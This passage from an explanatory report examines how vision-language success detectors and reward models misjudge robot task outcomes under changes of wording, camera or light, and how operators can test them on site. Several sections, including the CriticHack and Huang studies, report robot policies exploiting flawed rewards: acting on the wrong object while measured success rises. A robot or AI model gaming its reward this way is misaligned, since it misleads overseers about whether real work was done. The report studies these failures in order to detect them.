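After a false rejection, the robot is still on the right step, and the verifier can accept that step at the next check. A false acceptance gives the robot a bonus for unfinished work and switches it to the wrong reward. For example, the robot then earns rewards for carrying a cup it hasn't grasped.

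Frequent checks make false acceptances more likely. If a verifier wrongly accepts an unfinished step 5 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 20 checks is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Zhang and colleagues found that when a real VLM acted as the verifier, checking every 16 time steps gave a success rate of 12.7 per cent on one benchmark, while checking every 128 steps gave 31.4 per cent. On two other benchmarks, the best interval was different or the choice of interval hardly mattered.

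The same asymmetry appears when a robot uses a success detector's verdicts to choose its next command. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) corrupted these verdicts at rates of 10, 30 and 50 per cent. Corrupting 10 per cent did no harm. At higher rates, false positives cut performance drastically because the system moved on too early, while false negatives had a moderate effect.

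But unlike errors from a badly placed camera, these artificial errors are independent from one moment to the next, as the paper acknowledges for its own test. Suppose a detector misses 30 per cent of successes. If each check is independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. If the misses occur because the arm hides the cup in 30 per cent of episodes, all five checks fail in each of those episodes. Tests with random errors may therefore understate the harm that false negatives do after a change of view.

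A robot can learn to reproduce a persistent false positive, as in the earlier example of the arm blocking the camera, but not a random one. For example, in *CriticHack* (2026), policies trained on Robometer's rewards acted on the wrong object 9.2 percentage points more often than policies trained on the true reward. The task, layout and training algorithm were the same, so the reward caused the difference. The success rate also rose, so anyone tracking only that would have seen an improvement.

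Clutter can lead a reward model to score the wrong behavior highly. Liang and colleagues trained a real robot on tasks that included moving corn into a pot, and found that RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot handled something other than the target bowl. The resulting policy often dropped the corn into the dish rack instead of the pot. Robometer made this error less often, although the *CriticHack* results show that it isn't immune.

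Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give a theoretical reason for the asymmetry. Their agents use a VLM's score to estimate how close they are to the goal. If the estimate is too low, the harm to the final policy has a fixed upper limit. If the estimate is too high in some places, the agent goes there, finds more places with inflated estimates and moves further from the right path. Huang, Liu and colleagues could not derive a limit on the harm in this case.

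Huang and colleagues used two artificial reward models in a video game to test whether false positive rewards harm learning more than missed rewards. One model left out some of the correct rewards. The other kept them all but added small rewards of 0.1 at irrelevant places, each given only once. The second model harmed learning more. Huang and colleagues caution that their games rarely give any reward and need long sequences of actions, which may exaggerate the effect of false positives. In other tasks, rewarding a partly correct attempt can help the agent explore.

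Good results on recordings also did not guarantee that their VLM rewards would train agents well. In one game, 98 per cent of the test episodes that a fine-tuned model accepted were real successes. Yet agents trained with its rewards scored about 9 to 11, depending on the method, compared with 17 for agents trained without a VLM. False positives may not explain the whole gap, because the fixed list of instructions was also a poor fit for that game.

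### Why rejecting more attempts can backfire

A designer could reduce false positives by accepting only attempts with very high scores. In *VLAW* (2026), a VLM that answered yes or no labelled failed robot attempts as successes too often. Requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced false positives among 40 hand-labelled attempts.

Huang and colleagues give a reward once, when the score passes a high threshold, and subtract the share of recent time in which the VLM classified the same instruction as fulfilled. If that share is 30 per cent, the reward is 0.7 instead of 1. With one reward model, this change tripled the score on a navigation task, from 12.4 to 37.5, but lowered the score in another game from 9.4 to 8.0.

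A reward model that rejects too many successes can keep a robot from learning. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes one that accepted only 10 to 20 per cent of failures, and about 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were real successes. But it missed so many other successes that the policy failed to improve. A model that recognised most successes led to steady improvement over 200 training steps. In a 500-step run with such a model, the success rate rose at first, then collapsed as false positives came to dominate the accepted attempts.

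A short training run can make a reward look safer than it is. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), an early study of simulated agents, found that true performance rose along with the VLM's reward. It found no exploitation within its training budget, but performance could still collapse with longer training.

How many false positives a robot can tolerate also depends on how often it succeeds. Let *q* be its success rate, ρ the share of successes that the scorer accepts and α the share of failures that it accepts. The share of accepted attempts that are real successes, called precision, is

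$$\text{precision}=\frac{\rho q}{\rho q+\alpha(1-q)}$$

Suppose a scorer rewards 90 per cent of successful attempts (ρ = 0.9) and 10 per cent of failed ones (α = 0.1). If the robot succeeds half the time, 90 per cent of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, only 32 per cent are. If dim light then doubles α to 0.2, that share falls to 19 per cent. *OS-Themis* (2026), which trains agents to operate computer screens, therefore recommends reducing false positives even if the scorer then misses some successes, but only once it recognises enough successes for the agent to keep learning.

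A change of camera can move scores across a fixed threshold. If the new camera lowers every score, most successes may fall below the threshold, and a robot that had been learning well would stop receiving rewards for them. If it raises every score, some failures may score above the threshold and be rewarded. A robot early in training, when failures are most common, could then learn mostly from those failures.

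## What the findings mean for robots in homes and factories

Developers can already pay to use a VLM that judges whether a robot has finished its task. Google DeepMind offers one in its Gemini Robotics-ER family, and robot makers have begun to use these models in working plants. The companies have published average results and demonstrations, but very little about how the models' judgments change with wording, camera position or light.

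### What Google DeepMind publishes

In the April 2026 announcement of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, Graesser and Xu report success detection results separately for one camera view and for several. The model beat its predecessor and the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash on both tests. But Graesser and Xu warn that results can't be compared between the two tests, because they contain different examples. The examples with several views may be harder or easier, so a buyer can't tell how much a second camera helps by subtracting one result from the other. To find out, someone would have to score the same attempts with one view and with several.

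Graesser and Xu list occlusion, poor lighting and ambiguous instructions among the things that make visual judgment hard for robots, but they don't give separate results for any of the three.

The successor, ER 2, came out in July 2026. It judges success from raw video instead of still images, which Google says helps it catch spills and slips during a task. Google also reports that the model finds the moment when something happens, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is close enough for telling a robot that it can leave the table, but a robot that pours 50 millilitres a second would pour 50 millilitres too much if it stopped a second late.

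Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, states the model's limits. Lighting and low colour contrast can affect detection, output quality depends on the clarity of the prompt, and the model can give wrong information when a prompt is ambiguous or an input is unlike its training data. Google gives no figures for these effects, so a user can't tell at what light level detection becomes unreliable. It advises developers to crop or zoom in on small objects, to try a common synonym if a term isn't working, and to average the results of several queries when they need precision. Averaging is meant for outputs such as coordinates, and it won't correct a verdict that is wrong every time because the robot's arm hides the cup.

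Developers also write the question themselves. The sample prompt in Google's *Video understanding* asks when "the task" is successfully completed, without naming the task or defining success. If a developer copies it, the model has to infer both from the video.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users to exercise discretion before using the model in production, commercial or public settings. The company forbids safety-critical uses, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. So a plant can use the model to check whether a bracket is in its container, but not whether a person has left the robot's path.

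### Reports from working robots

Boston Dynamics added ER 1.6 to the software that interprets pictures from Spot, its four-legged inspection robot, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics integrates Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics model into Spot inspection platform* (2026). The software judges, for example, the position of a lever or whether an object is present, which is much the same as judging whether a cup is on a plate. The Robot Report repeats the company's promise of higher accuracy without giving figures, and adds that Boston Dynamics updates the models in the cloud without the customer having to do anything. An update that raises average accuracy can still make the software worse at judging one badly lit lever, and the customer might not know that anything had changed.

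In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picks metal brackets out of a bin and puts them into containers in the order the line needs. A Gemini Robotics-ER model tracks the workflow while another model moves the arms. The robot's success rate was 96 per cent. According to the chief executive of the robot's maker, cited in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

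That figure measures how often the robot succeeded, not how accurately the model tracked its work. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind has not disclosed the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 80 to almost 100 per cent, whereas 960 successes in 1,000 attempts would narrow it to about 95 to 97 per cent. If a model counted the successes, its errors would also affect the figure.

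Humanoid, a company that trains its robots around the clock on production tasks, saw the reward in one run rise from about 0.6 to 0.75. *KinetIQ Ascend* reports that the rise came from a change at the site and that the training had achieved nothing. The company had run about 10 per cent of the episodes with a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and the rewards for that copy rose just as much.

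Humanoid doesn't specify whether its rewards come from a VLM, but the same check would work if they did. If someone moves a lamp and the VLM starts giving higher scores for the same behavior, the frozen policy's rewards rise too. They would also rise if the task became easier, and the check can't distinguish the two cases, so someone still has to look at some of the episodes.

Sereact, a German company with robots in customers' warehouses, trains them with a learned reward based on force, motion and retries. *Learning from execution*, published by Air Street Press, reports that robots trained this way recovered from about 80 per cent of initial failures, compared with about 65 per cent for an earlier version that learned from yes-or-no success signals. It gives no error rates for the reward model, and Air Street Press belongs to an investment firm.

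No public data set shows how often a learned success detector is wrong in customers' homes or factories, or how often its output changes when someone rewords an instruction there. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) mentions a detector called ARMOR with results on warehouse recordings, but those recordings aren't public.

*FailBench* is the nearest substitute. It has 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, and three-quarters of the failures happened naturally instead of being staged. The best of 13 detectors, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, though newer models would probably do better. Detectors were close to perfect when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but on assembly tasks, where it depends on whether two parts are really in contact, none exceeded 60 per cent (guessing gets 50). When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended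 to answer "success".

### A kitchen and a production line

In a kitchen, the wording of a task, the camera's viewpoint and the scene's appearance can all change at once. One person asks the robot to put the cup on the plate, and another tells it to pop the mug on the saucer. The camera moves with the robot's head, the sun goes down, and someone leaves a cereal box on the table. Tests that change one thing at a time can miss the combined effect. Suppose a finished job scores 0.95 and the threshold for success is 0.8. A paraphrase lowers the score by 0.08, a new camera angle by 0.05 and evening light by 0.04. No single change takes the score below the threshold, but if the effects add up, the score falls to 0.78 and the robot starts the job again.

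A factory can store one sentence for each task and bolt the camera to a frame, but the parts will eventually change. A supplier may deliver polished brackets instead of matt ones, and the glare may hide the edge that shows whether a bracket is seated. Factory work also includes more of the contact tasks on which the *FailBench* detectors did worst.

Factories need very low error rates as well. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* puts the success rate that most real tasks require at 97 to 99.9 per cent or higher. Its example is a Xiaomi nut-inserting robot that took about four months to improve from 90.2 to 98 per cent. Humanoid's target is 99.9 per cent.

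A scorer that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of successes would be excellent for research, but it is of little use for checking a robot that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. In 10,000 attempts, the robot fails 10 times, while the scorer raises about 100 false alarms and catches at most 10 real failures. The measured success rate is about 99 per cent, so the scorer can't confirm that the robot has reached 99.9 per cent.

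### A knocked camera in 1,000 attempts

In a hypothetical example, a robot makes 1,000 attempts at a task and succeeds 800 times. Its success detector accepts 95 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures. Then someone knocks the camera, and the detector now accepts 85 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures. The robot makes another 1,000 attempts and again succeeds 800 times.

| | Before the knock | After the knock |
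|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 760 of 800 | 680 of 800 |
| Failures accepted | 10 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Reported successes | 770 | 720 |

The reported success rate falls by five points because the reward model makes more scoring errors. The number of missed failures rises from 10 to 40, and in a factory those 40 failed jobs go on to the next station. The number of finished jobs scored as failures rises from 40 to 120, and the robot repeats them. A manager who sees only the lower success rate might wrongly conclude that the robot has got worse and order more training.

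The reported success rate might not change. If the knocked camera led the detector to accept 90 per cent of successes and 25 per cent of failures, it would report 720 + 50 = 770 successes, the same as before, but miss five times as many failures. A steady reported rate therefore doesn't show that the scorer is working.

Someone who knows the detector's current error rates can recover the true success rate *q* from the reported rate *R*:

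$$q=\frac{R-\alpha}{\rho-\alpha}$$

As before, ρ is the share of successes that the detector accepts and α is the share of failures that it accepts. With the values from after the knock, the corrected success rate is (0.72 − 0.20)/(0.85 − 0.20) = 0.80, which is right. With the values from before the knock, it is (0.72 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.74. The accuracy of the correction depends on the latest measurement of ρ and α, which has to be made at the site.

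### A test on site

The tester first records the robot succeeding and failing at its own tasks in the room where it will work. Someone should judge each outcome by looking at the table or measuring the part, because a video doesn't always show whether the robot succeeded.

Failures are harder to collect than successes. A robot that succeeds 98 per cent of the time needs about 7,500 attempts to produce 150 failures, so the tester will have to stage most of them. A cup on the floor is too easy to recognise as a failure, so the staged failures should resemble the ordinary ones that Navasardyan and colleagues describe: a peg that stops just short of its hole, a gripper that seems closed but never touches the part, or a part released slightly too early.

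The scorer then judges each recording again under changed conditions:

- For wording, the tester collects paraphrases from the people who will use the robot and checks each one against the scene.
- For the camera, a second one films the same attempts from where the first would end up after a knock.
- For light, the tester leaves the finished scene untouched and photographs it under each lamp and at different times of day. If the scorer needs video, the tester can darken the recordings, which is a cruder test.

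The scorer should also judge the unchanged recordings a second time to show how many flips come from randomness. A report on 150 successes and 150 failures might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Condition | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 143 | 7 | 95.3% | – |
| Original, scored again | 142 | 8 | 94.7% | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase | 139 | 9 | 93.3% | 4.0% |
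| Camera moved 10 cm | 128 | 30 | 82.7% | 15.3% |
| Evening lamp | 141 | 8 | 94.3% | 2.3% |

The paraphrase changes 12 verdicts but lowers accuracy by only two points, because some of the changes correct earlier mistakes. Accuracy alone therefore understates the effect of rewording. The moved camera is the clear problem, and the two columns of accepted attempts show that it causes both false acceptances and false rejections.

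When a supplier replaces the model, the operator can score the recordings from the test with the new one, without using the robot. Google shut down ER 1.6 on 31 August 2026, four and a half months after its release, so anyone who had measured its errors on site had to measure again with ER 2. Old recordings can't show whether someone has knocked the camera since they were made. To check for that, the operator could photograph the same two scenes every day, one with the cup on the plate and one with the cup beside it, and compare the scores with the previous day's.

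### How many recordings are enough

Suppose the tester scores 300 different episodes under one paraphrase each and none of them flips. The true flip rate could still be above zero. If it is *p* and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest rate that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of this result is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

If a tester runs 300 episodes and sees no flips, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the flip rate is below about 1 per cent. With *n* episodes and no flips, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 episodes. If only half of the 300 episodes are failures, the limit for failures alone is about 2 per cent.

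Ten episodes with 30 paraphrases each also make 300 checks, but they are much weaker evidence. An episode can be so fragile that almost any rewording flips its verdict, for instance because the cup stands close to the plate's edge. If one episode in ten is fragile, ten randomly chosen episodes have a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of including no fragile one, in which case the tester would see no flips in 300 checks. Counting each episode once, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of fragile episodes is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 per cent.

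How much the extra checks are worth depends on how similar the results within an episode are. If each of *N* checks belongs to a group of *m* on the same episode, and κ is the correlation between results in a group, the number of independent checks is effectively

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\kappa}$$

With *N* = 300, *m* = 30 and κ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 19. A test with no flips provides no estimate of κ, so the safe choice is to count episodes. The same problem arises if the tester records all 300 episodes on one sunny afternoon, because the episodes may be independent in cup position but include only one sample of the weather.

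Measuring accuracy also requires large samples. The Robot Report cites NVIDIA's calculation that, at a success rate of 90 per cent, narrowing a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10 percentage points to 2 raises the number of attempts needed from 70 to 1,030. Researchers usually compare robot policies on 20 to 30 real attempts, according to Navasardyan and colleagues. A sample of that size can reveal that a scorer is badly wrong in a new room, but it is too small to establish that one is accurate enough for a production line.

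### Choosing a remedy

A factory can easily use one fixed sentence for each task, so that rephrasing can no longer flip the result. Any error caused by that sentence will persist, however, so the operator should compare a few candidate sentences on the site's recordings or use an automated wording search. In a home, software could translate the user's request into a standard instruction before scoring, but the translation may change the meaning, for example by turning "beside the plate" into "on the plate".

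Cropping the image to the region that shows the outcome takes little effort and no retraining. Navasardyan and colleagues found that it raised the best detector's balanced accuracy by about 2.4 points. A fixed camera in a factory can use the same crop every time, while a home robot has to find the region first. Extra reasoning did not give the same benefit, and the models tended to reason for longer on the cases they got wrong.

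A second camera costs more, since someone has to mount it and keep it in place. There is good evidence that it helps when the scorer was trained to use both views together, but the evidence for general-purpose VLMs is mixed. The extra camera is most worth the money where one view can't show the outcome at all. A factory can find the right camera position once. In a home, the robot may have to use its wrist camera instead, and it can move its arm to get another view.

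The evidence on adapting a scorer to the site is mixed. Chen's fine-tuning of RoboJev helped on the familiar robot but not in unfamiliar laboratories. In *FailBench*, all five specialised detectors that could be compared with the models they were built from did worse than those models. Yet *Guardian* (2025), which presents one of the specialised detectors in that test, reports that its detector raised a simulated robot's success rate on new tasks from 45 to 54 per cent. A VLM not trained on robot failures was so poor at telling success from failure that it made a real robot perform worse in normal runs.

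One explanation for these results is that training on failures helps mainly under conditions like those in the training data. Such training may be enough for a factory with one task and one camera, as long as the parts don't change. Adjusting the threshold needs far fewer labelled recordings than fine-tuning and is easy to undo, so it makes sense to try it first. Other ways to adapt are to use reference frames from the same room or a reward based on object positions, like FLORA's, but both require demonstrations of each task.

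Human spot checks have the most direct evidence behind them because they measure the error itself. They work best on a random sample of the attempts that the scorer accepted, since these include the failures it missed. In the knocked-camera example, 1.3 per cent of accepted attempts were failures before the knock and 5.6 per cent after it. Someone who checked 50 accepted attempts would find, on average, about three failures after the knock, compared with fewer than one before. At ten seconds per attempt, the check would take just over eight minutes.

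Having people check robots' work costs more as the number of robots grows. Sacra's *Intervention decline drives Weave margins*, a piece of investor research, describes a laundry-folding robot whose maker has remote staff fix a bad fold in five to ten seconds whenever the robot gets stuck. The maker's profit depends on reducing how often staff step in. The company Humanoid plans to treat its supervisors' interventions as a signal of failure, which adds no labour. But a supervisor steps in only after noticing a problem, so a bracket that looks seated but isn't would still count as a success. Remote checks also let strangers see inside people's homes.

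Sensors that don't rely on light could help with the contact tasks that cameras judge badly. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated a two-armed robot and kept only the attempts that the robot's own check had marked as successes. Of these, 48 per cent had actually failed when the task was to pass a cube from one hand to the other, and 32 per cent when it was to put a peg in a socket. One failure detector used only the speeds of the arm joints, and another used the position and size of the object in the final image.

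| Task | Failures caught from joint speeds | Failures caught from the image |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Insert a peg | 65% | 94% |

Joint speeds worked less well on the task where contact mattered more, and adding force readings made no measurable difference. Bedi regards the joint-speed results as an upper limit because they depend on tiny differences that a real sensor's noise would hide. The image detector wasn't a VLM and had learned from this exact scene, so its results don't show what a VLM would detect.

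Glare and rewording of the task can't affect a sensor placed where the outcome happens, such as a switch that closes when the bracket is seated, though the sensor can still break or stick. Bedi didn't test one. Such switches are practical in a plant that repeats one task thousands of times a day, but not under every plate in a home.

### Who could run the test

The robot's maker has the most recordings and can test a new model on thousands of episodes before releasing it. But it doesn't have the customer's kitchen or parts, and it benefits from a good result. Google invites developers to send 10 to 50 labelled images of specific failures. These may improve later models, but they don't measure how the current one performs at the developers' sites.

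The operator can test the scorer in the room where the robot will work. A factory usually has people who already inspect parts, and they could label 300 attempts in a few days. A household has no such staff, so the maker would have to build a short version of this test into the robot's set-up. The robot could ask the user to put a cup on a plate and then beside it, photograph both arrangements in daylight and in the evening, and have the user phrase the request in a few different ways. Ten minutes of this would detect only large errors, such as accepting a cup beside the plate when the user asked for it on the plate.

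An outside assessor is the most credible choice when a buyer has to compare products or when a mistake is expensive. Assessors would need access to the scorer, and makers would have to tell them when it changes. *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* (Ando, 2026) proposes "deployment-evidence cards" as a standard way to report how a robot performs at a site and the range of site conditions that the evidence covers. For a success detector, such a card could give the model version, the exact instructions, the camera positions and light levels tested, the two error rates, the flip rates and the number of separate episodes. An operator who later moves the camera beyond the range on the card would know that the error rates no longer apply.
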